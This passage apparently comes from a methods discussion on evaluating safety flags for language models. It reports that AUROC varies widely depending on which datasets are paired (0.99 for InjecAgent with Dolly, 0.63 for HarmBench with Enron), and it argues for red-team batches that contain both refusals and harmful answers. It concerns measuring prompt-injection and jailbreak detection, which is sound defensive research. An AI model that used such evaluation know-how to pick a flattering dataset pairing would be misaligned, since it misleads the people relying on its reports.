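With these rates, the formula for a flag gives an AUROC of 0.99 for InjecAgent with Dolly, but 0.63 for HarmBench with Enron. An analyst who takes the missing class from another dataset can therefore change the AUROC substantially by choosing a different dataset. One batch of red-team prompts that produces both refusals and harmful answers is better evidence than thousands of harmless prompts from another dataset.
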